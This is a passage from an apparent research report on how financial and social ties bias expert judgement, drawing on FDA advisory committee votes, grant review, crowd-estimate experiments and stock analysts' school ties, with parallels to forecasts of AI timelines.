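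The third experiment came closest to testing a social tie. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns, hobbies and families. All the agents received the same fee. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, so working for someone was enough to bias the estimates. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's interest by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million, but this gap could be due to chance. Getting acquainted made no significant difference, though this does not show that friendship adds no bias.

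The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations but underestimated by how much. In the third experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.6 million. Both groups' valuations were about $2.5 million from the professors' figure. More than half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only a quarter were. An expert who sincerely reports that her friendships have had little effect on her forecast may therefore be wrong.

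In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reduced the bias with a simple exercise. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before predicting the award. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves. The exercise may have worked partly because its instructions warned students that the judge might disappoint them, which hinted at which way to adjust their predictions.

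### Seeing other people's answers

People can also influence one another when they have no side to take. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate six quantities, including Switzerland's population density and the number of murders there in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times, and between rounds they saw either the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing. They sat in separate cubicles and were paid only for accuracy, so they gained nothing by conforming.

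When students could see other answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The students nonetheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that helps to explain what happened:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

Suppose three experts forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050 for something that will happen in 2045. The squared error of their average forecast is 25, which equals the average of their individual squared errors (91.7) minus the variance of their forecasts (66.7). After they talk, their forecasts become 2038, 2040 and 2042. Two of the three experts are now closer to the true date, and the average individual squared error has fallen to 27.7. But the variance has also fallen, to 2.7, and the average forecast is still 2040,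 so the group's forecast is no more accurate than before. The true date is also now outside the range of their forecasts, so an official who treats that range as a guide to the uncertainty would be misled.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group that saw no one else's answers. Everyone in a decentralised network has the same number of contacts, while a few people in a centralised one have far more than the rest. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, saw their contacts' answers and could revise their own. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the decentralised groups' estimates improved and centralisation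 undermined accuracy.

In DeGroot's model, a decentralised group whose members are all equally stubborn would keep the same average. The average can improve if people with better first guesses revise less. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 110 and 190, so their average is 150. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, to 118, and the second moves halfway towards the first, to 150, their average falls to 134. In his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) adds a second experiment, on financial forecasts, and concludes that seeing others' answers can improve both individual and group accuracy under the right conditions.

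### Why the two experiments disagree

Network shape can't be the whole explanation, because Lorenz's groups were decentralised too. Everyone in them saw the same information about everyone else.

The results are also closer than the titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that seeing others' answers slightly reduced the collective error, especially when students saw only the average. They had only 24 group answers in each condition (two questions in each of 12 sessions), so they could have missed a modest improvement.

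The results also depend on how one calculates a group's answer. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average first answer up to 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 132. The ordinary average that some students saw was far too high, and moving towards it would have raised the geometric mean, which was too low. Some of the slight improvement may therefore have come from two errors that partly cancelled.

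Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. In their model, one randomly chosen person receives a share ω of the influence and the whole group divides the rest equally:

group's answer = ω × (that person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all guesses)

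If nine people guess 150 for the Swiss population density and one guesses 25,000, their average is 2,635. If ω is one third and the influential person is one of the nine, the group's answer falls to about 1,807, which is still far too high but closer to the true figure of 184. In the one case in ten where the influential person made the wild guess, the answer rises to about 10,090. Centralisation therefore usually helps here, but has a small chance of making the error much larger. The model measures how often a centralised group comes closer to the truth, so it doesn't account for the size of that rare error.

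In the experimental data too, centralised influence went with smaller errors when the first guesses had a long tail of very high values, and with larger errors when they followed a bell curve. Almaatouq and colleagues reject the idea that decentralised groups are always better, whereas Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. The reanalysis gives good reason to think that the distribution of guesses matters as well, although it covers only numerical questions whose answers can't be negative.

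Forecasts of human-level AI probably have a long tail too, since no date can be earlier than today and some people will give dates centuries away. An organiser can deal with that by reporting the median, without giving anyone extra influence. Many people at the centre of the AI field are there because they build the systems, so they aren't a random sample of the field and may share the same bias. If they do, following them would spread it. Their confidence may also spread. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which people made their predictions worse after seeing how confident others were.

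### Minutes in a laboratory and years in a field

Malmendier and Schmidt's sessions lasted about an hour, and some agents spent a few minutes of that getting acquainted with their clients. The professor with four former students at AI laboratories has known them for years, and a longer tie might produce a larger bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. But old friends can also disagree openly with little risk, and someone who has watched a laboratory miss its deadlines for ten years may discount its promises. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether longer ties increase or reduce bias.

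They also leave out the main benefit of knowing insiders, which is learning things outsiders don't know. Murrie's experts all read the same files, and the motorcyclists and drivers also shared one set, because any difference in information would have spoiled the comparison. The experiments can therefore isolate bias, but with no difference in information, they can't show whether a biased insider is more accurate than an unbiased outsider.

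The assigned roles also made it obvious which answer would please the client, since prosecutors want high risk scores and sellers want high valuations. A forecaster would find it much harder to tell which AI timeline would please a friend at a laboratory. She might welcome an early date as a compliment to her work, or dislike it because it invites regulation.

Researchers could adapt Murrie's experiment to AI forecasters by giving them all the same evidence and telling half that an AI company had commissioned the forecast and half that a safety charity had. This would test loyalty to a client but not friendship, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people long-term friends. To study lasting ties, researchers have to use records of real decisions, where people have chosen their own friends and employers.

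## Voting and payment records from medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. When an application is hard to judge, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts for a recommendation. It has more than 30 such committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The meetings' transcripts and vote counts are public, and members have to report their financial interests, so researchers can check whether people with ties to a company vote differently on its products.

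Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* describes a typical meeting. The company seeking approval, known as the sponsor, and the FDA's staff each prepare briefing material and give presentations. The committee members question them and then debate among themselves, usually for most of a day. Finally they vote on questions the FDA has set, such as whether the product is safe, whether it works, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Most members are doctors or scientists, but some represent patients or consumers.

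The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed it in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more often the one that favoured approval.

A committee vote is partly a forecast, because members must predict how a product will perform in millions of people from trials on far fewer. It is an easier forecast than an AI timeline, because members all receive the same briefing material and problems with a drug often emerge within a few years. The records leave out anyone the FDA barred because of a conflict of interest, so they may understate the effect of the strongest ties.

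### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) has the largest set of votes. It covers 15,739 individual votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had financial ties with members who had none, and reports the differences as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that members with a tie had twice the odds of voting for the sponsor.

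The last column of the table converts the odds into percentages, assuming for illustration that a member with no ties votes for the sponsor 60 percent of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

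Companies use the advisory boards in the bottom row to get advice from outside doctors, and these boards are separate from the FDA's committees. The nine-point rise in the second row is close to Pham-Kanter's public estimate. According to AJMC, a medical news outlet, she told a conference that a financial tie to the sponsor may make a vote for approval about 10 percentage points more likely.

The Milbank Quarterly (2014), which published the study, called it surprising that members with several ties showed no such bias. One explanation is that a vote for the sponsor's drug may hurt a competitor that also pays the member, so the member has no financial reason to lean either way.

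Another explanation is that companies compete to hire the best experts. Someone who advises five companies may know more than someone who advises one, and can risk annoying any of them. If so, the number of ties matters mostly as a sign of skill and independence.

The way companies choose advisers could also produce the pattern, even if the money changed no one's mind. A company is likely to approach doctors who already think well of its drug and would have voted for it anyway. This could explain much of the 4.97 figure. Doctors who work for several rival companies are less likely to strongly favor one product.

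The difference between members with one tie and members with several may also be smaller than it looks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.16, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, so members with several ties could be just as biased as members with one. The 4.97 is also imprecise, with an interval from roughly 1.6 to 15. It is good evidence that advisory board members vote differently, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

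A researcher could learn more by comparing the same person's votes before and after they join a company's board, which would hold their skill and temperament roughly constant. But a board member receives a fee and also gets to know the company's staff, so the researcher couldn't tell from the votes whether the money or the relationships mattered.

In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate skill from bias with a statistical model of voting. Committee members with industry ties generally publish more and win more research grants. In the model, financial ties are associated with both greater skill and a higher probability of voting for a drug, and removing the ties would change members' votes only slightly. This supports the idea that ties are partly a mark of expertise. The results depend on the model's assumptions, though, because nobody observes skill or bias directly.

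The direction of the result can depend on how a tie is defined. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but significantly less likely under a broader measure. They found stronger evidence that votes depend on members' characteristics, such as expertise.

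*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a 2026 systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, covers 18 studies of these committees. Depending on the study, between 15 percent and over 70 percent of meetings had a voting member with a conflict of interest. The evidence that conflicts changed votes was mixed overall, and some studies found no significant association.

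The review's results for public speakers were much more consistent. Patients, doctors and campaigners can address the committee in an open session, and those with financial conflicts were more likely to praise the product in every study of the question, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. About a quarter of speakers disclosed a conflict. In a newer study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, the share was 43 percent, according to Mass General Brigham, whose researchers carried it out.

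Selection probably explains some of the contrast. The FDA picks and screens committee members, whereas speakers decide whether to come. A patient who did well on a drug has a reason to speak in its favour and may also have met the company through the drug's trial. If the same holds for AI, volunteered statements about timelines should reflect the speakers' ties more strongly than answers from a panel that someone else chose. No one has tested this.

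The results so far show that some paid experts lean towards the company that pays them. Because these results all concern money, they provide little evidence about an expert who has friends in a company but no income from it.

### Conflicts of appearance

The FDA has a category for ties that fall short of a direct financial conflict. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, described it in testimony to the agency (CSPI, 2024). A "section 208" conflict is a direct financial interest in the subject of the meeting, and a "section 502" conflict is anything else that might make a member appear partial. The FDA can let members with either kind take part, but it publishes only the waivers for section 208 conflicts.

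Xu and colleagues (2017), a team that included FDA staff, examined how members with section 502 conflicts voted. These conflicts are the official category closest to a purely social tie. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, at least one voting member had such a conflict at 27 percent of the 385 meetings reviewed.

This category is still a poor proxy for friendship. The FDA's form lists these ties under "Other Involvements" and gives as examples research that the member initiated and gifts of research materials, so much of the category is indirect money or goods. These members' votes therefore could not show how friendship affects voting. Outsiders also can't separate the social ties from the rest, because the FDA has never published the section 502 waivers.

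Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, got around the secrecy by looking up the ties themselves. They searched the web for charities and patient groups in which the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees were active, then checked those groups' annual reports for donations from drug companies. These donations go to the organisation, and the representative may work there unpaid.

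Thirty-eight percent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative whose group took money from a drug company. At 11 percent of the meetings, the donor was the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, since Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as unfunded if they couldn't identify its donors. They did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

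The method used with medical voting and payment records would also suit research on AI forecasts. Many people who comment on AI risk belong to institutes and charities whose donors are public, so a researcher could trace those funding links without asking anyone to list their friends.

### Unpaid colleagues of paid doctors

A payment to one expert can also affect people who never received it. In *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, Agha and Zeltzer (2022) studied this using US prescriptions of three new anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Between 2014 and 2016, the manufacturers gave doctors $103 million in fees, meals and other benefits related to these drugs.

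About a third of family doctors and heart specialists accepted meals, usually worth less than $40, linked to each drug. Fewer than 1 percent received fees for speaking, consulting or similar work, but these fees made up two thirds of the money. The typical fee was over $2,000, and the fees went disproportionately to specialists with many professional contacts.

Agha and Zeltzer used insurance records to find those contacts, counting two doctors as peers if both had treated at least 11 of the same patients in 2013, the year before the prescription data begin. Doctors who share that many patients often have a real working relationship. In an earlier survey, 82 percent of pairs who shared nine or more patients said they referred patients to each other or asked each other's advice, compared with 19 percent of pairs who shared only one.

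Agha and Zeltzer then looked at how a doctor's prescriptions changed just after a peer received a fee. Because some doctors were always keener on new drugs, they compared each doctor with their own earlier record. Looking at peers also helps with the selection problem in the committee votes. A company may pay a doctor because it expects her to prescribe more, but it has not chosen her colleagues for that reason.

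After a doctor received a fee, each peer prescribed about 2 percent more of the company's drug. That is about a twentieth of the effect on the paid doctor, but paid doctors had more than 60 peers on average, so the effects on peers would add up to roughly three times the effect on the paid doctor. The peer effect was stronger between doctors who shared more patients, and it also appeared between doctors in different practices.

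Over three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the three drugs by 23 percent, and about a quarter of that increase came through peers. Agha and Zeltzer think the peer share is an underestimate, because shared patients reveal only some of a doctor's professional relationships.

Prescriptions of the new drugs rose both for patients to whom guidelines recommended them and for patients who should not have been taking them. Neither the paid doctors nor their peers moved closer to the guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The rise may therefore not reflect useful information that the peers had learned, although the drugs did have merits, such as fewer interactions with other medicines and no need for regular blood tests. Agha and Zeltzer say this comparison with guidelines falls short of a full assessment of whether patients were better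 or worse off.

This study comes closer than the committee votes to showing how a tie can affect someone who was not paid. The effect still begins with a fee, though, paid to someone that person is tied to. It is also unclear whether friendship or trust explains the effect. Many of the fees were for talks, which colleagues may have attended. A family doctor might also have seen a heart specialist prescribe the drug to a patient they shared, and then prescribed it to others.

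The closest parallel in AI forecasting would be an academic who has no conflicts of interest to declare but regularly works with a paid adviser to an AI laboratory. If the parallel holds, a rule that excluded only the adviser would leave some of the influence in place. Agha and Zeltzer similarly argue in VoxEU, an economics website, that when one hospital limits payments to its own staff, its doctors still hear from paid doctors elsewhere.

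### Reviewers close to the applicant's work

Li's study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides evidence about ties that involve no company money. Reviewers counted as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work. They received no fee from the applicant, but they may still have wanted money to go to their own area of science. Li quotes a neurotoxicology reviewer who admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

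Li's model shows how bias and expertise would each affect a reviewer's recommendations. A neutral reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality is above a threshold, U. A close reviewer gets a personal benefit, B, if the project wins funding, and so recommends any application above U − B. But a close reviewer also judges quality more accurately.

Suppose reviewers with no connection to the applicants fund 60 percent of strong applications and 40 percent of weak ones. The other rows of this invented example show what could happen when reviewers are close to the applicants.

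| Reviewers | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not close | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Close, expertise only | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Close, bias only | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Close, both | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |

Bias raises the average result for close applicants, while expertise widens the gap between strong and weak applications. A researcher can measure the two separately by knowing which applications were strong, but not by knowing only that close applicants won more often.

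Li judged each application by the citations to articles that came out of it. To find these articles, Li matched the application's title to work the applicant published soon afterwards, and left out work published late enough that the grant could have affected it.

This measure of quality is imperfect. The scientists whom reviewers cite are probably better than average in ways the measure misses, so a committee that rewarded this hidden merit would look biased. To avoid this problem, Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members, who have more influence. Li confirms in an appendix that these applicants were statistically similar in quality.

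As a further check, Li compared the same applicants across meetings with different numbers of close reviewers on the committee. This comparison doesn't rely on the distinction between permanent and temporary members, but it would mislead if applicants happened to submit their best proposals when the committee had the most close reviewers.

The result showed both bias and expertise, a version of the table's bottom row. In the 2013 draft, the link between scores and outcomes was over 50 percent stronger for applicants who shared a research area with at least one permanent member.

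Some of this apparent expertise could be shared taste. The reviewers work in the same field as the scientists who will later cite the research, so both groups may favour a fashionable topic regardless of its merit. The calculation also omits the effect on people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a "clubby" field may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. If so, favouritism could deprive a field of good scientists while still appearing efficient when measured by citations per grant.

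AI researchers could adapt the test by using events that did and didn't happen by a set date in place of strong and weak applications. Forecasters with an information advantage should give higher probabilities than outsiders to the events that happened and lower probabilities to those that didn't. Forecasters who are only biased towards fast progress should give higher probabilities than outsiders to both.

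### Votes in turn and votes at once

Committee members can also influence one another, whatever their ties to the company. Until the summer of 2007, FDA committee members voted in turn. The chair picked a member, who announced and explained their vote, and then the next member did the same. From 1 August 2007, everyone voted at once by pressing a button and gave their reasons afterwards.

The FDA switched its advisory committees from voting in turn to voting simultaneously to prevent herding, in which people set aside their own judgment to follow earlier voters. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had herded. In their model, about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and members actually did so in an average of 9 percent of the votes cast in turn. Temporary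 members were more prone to herding than regular ones.

Even a nine percent rate of herd voting could greatly affect how united a committee appears. Pham-Kanter's data contain between 13 and 14 votes per question, so that rate would mean about 1.2 herd votes on each. One such vote is enough to turn a single dissent into unanimity, and an official reading the result would not know that a member with doubts had voted with the majority.

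The share of unanimous votes did fall. Chan and Markou examined 1,091 questions from 563 drug and device meetings between 1999 and 2016. Committees were unanimous on about 45 percent of the questions before the change and 26 percent after it. After adjusting for differences in the products and committees, Chan and Markou found a smaller fall, from 45 to 32 percent.

Chan and Markou think herding is only part of the explanation. A member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before casting her own can sit quietly through the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what the others know. To test this, they used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words spoken in each meeting were spread. The spread grew after 2007. Members also asked one another more questions by name, and the quieter ones did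 more of the talking.

They attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions, and the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the estimate for the remainder is almost as large as the part that discussion explains, only less certain, so the analysis is still quite consistent with the herding that Newham and Midjord found.

The recommendations may have improved as well. Before the change, committees recommended 70 drugs that the FDA approved, and 6 of them later left the market over safety or efficacy. After the change, 5 out of 145 did. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The share that later received the FDA's most serious safety warning also fell, from 14 out of 43 to 6 out of 68, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the newer drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems were less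 likely to have appeared.

All the committees switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also limiting conflict waivers during these years. Chan and Markou adjusted for the value of members' declared conflicts, but they could not rule out the effects of every other change in that period.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove influence from the earlier discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* studied one FDA panel for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats caused them to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. When members voted in turn, late voters were also more likely to be in the minority.

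That looks like the opposite of herding, since a late voter who follows the others should join the majority. But the study included only votes with at least one dissenter, so it left out the meetings where everybody had followed the others. The result is better evidence that seating matters than that herding is rare.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a working paper that also draws on the meeting transcripts, estimates that deliberation significantly increases the accuracy of FDA committees, so none of this is a reason to stop experts from deliberating together.

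Herding can happen among strangers, so it doesn't depend on money or lasting ties. But Chan and Markou did measure one kind of social tie, which was how often committee members had served together before. Committees whose members were more familiar with one another had wider-ranging discussions, perhaps because people are less afraid of looking foolish in front of colleagues they know. Discussions also ranged more widely on committees with larger declared conflicts of interest. Chan and Markou suggest that the FDA lets people with conflicts serve when they have rare expertise, and that these people bring knowledge the others lack.

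## Forecast records of financial analysts with ties to the firms they cover

Stock analysts' records are a better place to look for an information advantage than those of FDA committee members. Analysts make more predictions, and share prices usually show within a year how good those predictions were. It can take years to find out whether an FDA committee voted well, and the average member in Pham-Kanter's data voted on only about 11 questions.

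Sell-side analysts work for brokerages or investment banks. They publish profit forecasts for listed companies and recommend whether investors should buy, hold or sell the shares. Every recommendation has a date, so researchers can calculate what an investor would have earned by following it. Analysts need to talk to the companies' executives, who understand the business better than outsiders do. But executives want good ratings, and they can reward analysts who provide them.

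### What a shared university was worth

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, tested whether analysts give better advice about companies run by people who attended their own university. They counted an analyst as tied to a company if its chief executive, finance chief or chairman had attended the same university as the analyst. A wider definition also included board members.

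Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy report in an earlier working paper (2008) that they found analysts' degrees through web searches and a financial regulator's records, and took executives' degrees from a commercial database. Their sample had 1,820 analysts and 56,994 recommendations on US stocks between 1993 and 2006, or about 31 recommendations per analyst.

A shared university is a weak sign of friendship. Graduation years were missing for 70 percent of the analysts, so many of these pairs may have studied decades apart and never met. But the analyst chose a university long before forming a view of the company, so the view can't have caused the tie. In AI, a professor's optimism can attract students who go on to work at AI laboratories, so the professor's ties to those laboratories may be a result of the optimism.

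Cohen and colleagues measured how well the advice performed by building two hypothetical portfolios. One contained every stock that a tied analyst rated "buy" or "strong buy", and the other contained those that untied analysts rated that way. They bought each stock at the end of the trading day after the recommendation, which excluded any price jump the recommendation caused. Each stock stayed in the portfolio until the analyst downgraded it, stopped covering it, or went a year without issuing a new recommendation.

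Over the whole period, recommendations with a school tie earned up to 6.60 percent a year more than those without one. The working paper gives a real case with the names and dates changed. "Mr Smith" had a school tie to a company and upgraded its stock from "hold" to "buy" in February 1993. The next day the company announced higher profits than expected. In October another company he had a school tie to offered to buy the first. By December the share price had risen 78.6 percent, while an analyst with no tie to either company had kept the stock at "hold" and eventually stopped covering it.

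The same pattern ran through Mr Smith's career, so a single lucky call is unlikely to explain it. After adjusting for the kind of stock, his "buy" recommendations on companies he had ties to beat the market benchmark by 1.17 percent a month, compared with 0.01 percent for his other "buy" recommendations.

Better average returns don't rule out favouritism. Suppose an analyst without ties recommends ten stocks that return 10 percent on average. An analyst with ties uses inside news to pick ten stocks that return 20 percent on average, then adds the stocks of five poor companies because old friends run them, and these return 5 percent. Her fifteen stocks return 15 percent on average, so she beats the other analyst even though she chose a third of them out of friendship.

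Tied analysts' "sell" recommendations were no better than anyone else's, which suggests that something like this may have happened. Cohen and colleagues suggest that executives may have shared only good news with people from their old university, or that the analysts may have heard the bad news too and tacitly agreed not to act on it. Either way, investors would learn more about a company's prospects when they were good than when they were bad.

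If friends at AI laboratories behave the same way, an outside expert would hear about successful training runs but not failed ones, and would therefore predict earlier AI timelines. This is an extrapolation from stock ratings, and laboratory staff may talk more freely about failures than chief executives do.

### A rule that cut off the information and left the ties

Two things could explain why tied analysts did better. Executives may have told them things in private, or people from the same university may have known which of their fellow graduates were good managers. A change in US law helped to separate these explanations.

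In October 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD). It requires a company that intentionally reveals important information to reveal it to all investors at once. If an executive reveals such information by accident, the company has 24 hours to publish it. The Commission wanted to stop "a privileged few" from profiting from access to insiders.

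The rule made private tips illegal but left analysts' university ties to firms in place. The table, calculated from the monthly figures in the published paper's appendix, shows how much more "buy" recommendations earned when the analyst had such a tie.

| Who shared a university with the analyst | Before Regulation FD | After Regulation FD |
|---|---|---|
| A senior manager | 9.36% a year | 3.1% a year |
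| A senior manager or board member | 8.16% a year | 1.7% a year |

Cohen and colleagues describe the later premium as nearly zero, and neither figure in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 3.1 percent estimate is imprecise, however, and the true premium could have been as high as about 7 percent. The appendix also reports four tests of the size of the fall, using both definitions of a tie, each with and without an adjustment for the type of stock. Two of the four results are statistically significant at the usual threshold. The evidence that ties helped before 2000 is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rule ended the advantage.

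Even so, the change after the rule took effect suggests something the returns alone could not show, that the tied analysts had most likely been getting information from the company through their ties. Greater talent, a better university or insight into an old classmate's character could also have given them an advantage, but that advantage would not have disappeared in October 2000. Cohen and colleagues got almost the same result when they looked only at analysts who worked both before and after the rule.

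School ties also helped analysts' reputations. Before the rule, an analyst with one standard deviation more school ties than average had a 13.6 percent chance of being voted an "All-Star" in a magazine's annual ranking, compared with 9.2 percent for the average analyst. After the rule, ties made no difference to an analyst's chance of being voted an All-Star. The All-Stars' recommendations earned no more than other analysts', so an organiser who picked a panel by reputation would have got well-connected analysts without getting better stock picks.

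Other changes in those years could have contributed to the fall, such as regulators' investigations of analysts' conflicts of interest, which led to a large settlement with the investment banks in 2003. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found that mutual fund managers earned more on companies to which they had school ties, and that advantage did not shrink much after Regulation FD. They suggest that fund managers may have gained from their ties in a different way.

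Britain provides a comparison because its disclosure rules didn't change in the same way in 2000. IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010) reports that the premium there stayed large, at 24 percent a year. But the British data cover an average of 26 analysts a year and only 310 recommendations in total from 1993 to 1999, so a sizeable change could easily have gone unnoticed. British law had also restricted selective disclosure since the 1980s, so if the premium was real, it had lasted for years despite this.

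Regulation FD didn't end private conversations in the United States either. Over a decade after the rule, accounting researchers surveyed more than 700 American analysts. One of the researchers, Sharp, told IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014) that they had expected the rule to make private conversations much less useful, but managers still seemed to give valuable information to certain analysts. The school-tie premium may have faded partly because executives became more careful about whom they talked to.

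### Favours and lost access

In *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, Westphal and Clement (2008) found that top executives do favours for analysts when their companies have bad news, and that analysts return the favours with relatively positive ratings. They surveyed and interviewed analysts and chief executives from 2000 to 2004, according to International Business Times. Sixty-three percent of the analysts said they had received a favour, such as career advice, a meeting with the analyst's clients or help getting into a private club.

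According to a press report quoted in *To Get Good Research, Phone the Analyst, Don’t Read his Reports* (Salmon, 2007), executives did more favours for analysts the further their company's profits fell short of expectations. Analysts who had received two favours were 50 percent less likely than their colleagues to downgrade the company after poor results.

These favours are more worrying than general friendliness because executives offered them just when an honest analyst might have had to lower a rating. But executives presumably choose whom to help. If they picked analysts who already liked the company, those analysts would have been slower to downgrade it anyway, and the 50 percent figure would exaggerate the effect of the favours. In Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment, by contrast, the decision makers could not have had any earlier loyalty to the giver.

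Executives also punished analysts who downgraded their firms, doing them fewer favours and cutting back personal access. Westphal and Clement found that this retaliation deterred other analysts from giving negative ratings. An analyst who had never accepted a favour could therefore become more lenient after seeing a colleague punished.

Dawn Matsumoto and Shuping Chen analysed roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 and found that companies often gave less information to analysts who rated them unfavourably, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

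Companies can also choose which analysts the public hears on earnings calls, where managers present results and then take questions. Cohen, Lou and Malloy found that companies that called on more favourable analysts later had more disappointing profits and more often had to correct their accounts. Companies were also more likely to call on these analysts when they had barely met expectations or when their executives were about to sell shares. Investors who bet against such companies and bought others could have earned up to 18 percent a year, which suggests that other investors had not allowed for how the companies chose their questioners.

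The analysts with the best access to a firm often have the strongest reason to judge it kindly. Like the grant reviewers who were both biased and better informed, they can give useful advice that still leans towards the people they know. An analyst who became stricter to correct this bias could lose some of the information that made the advice valuable.

An analyst who publishes a flattering rating may not believe it. Salmon suspects that analysts return favours in print because executives will read the report, and that they are more candid with clients on the telephone. He offers no data, but if he is right, ties to a firm distort what analysts say in public more than what they think. An AI expert could similarly give one forecast in an interview and another in an anonymous survey.

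Analysts can also be biased toward companies they have no personal relationship with. Investment banks often work in groups to sell a company's new shares, and smaller banks depend on larger ones to invite them. In *Does Reciprocity Affect Analysts’ Incentives to Release Timely Information*, Mao and Song (2021) found that analysts at banks that rely on such invitations were slow to publish bad news about the larger banks' clients, although their own bank earned no fees from those clients. A disclosure form that covered only dealings with the company would not have revealed this pressure.

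### Analysts who later worked for the company

Some analysts later join companies they have rated, so researchers can examine how they treated a future employer. An academic who hopes for a job at an AI laboratory is in a similar position.

In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied analysts who joined the boards of companies they had covered. These analysts met the regulators' definition of independent directors. Yet 82.0 percent of their recommendations had been "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9 percent for other analysts. They had also performed worse than their peers, so superior insight probably doesn't explain their optimism.

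This may be purely a selection effect. A board that reads twenty analysts' reports and invites the most enthusiastic analyst to join gets a sympathetic director without changing anyone's mind. An AI company that appointed an outside adviser in the same way could truthfully say it had never paid or pressured the person before the appointment.

*The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) looked for bias in the last year before analysts joined a company they covered. Compared with other analysts, they were more optimistic about their future employer in their profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations, and more pessimistic about the other companies they covered. Lourie thinks this suggests a deliberate attempt to win favour, but can't completely rule out more innocent explanations. For example, an analyst may want to work for a company because she sincerely thinks it is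 better than its rivals.

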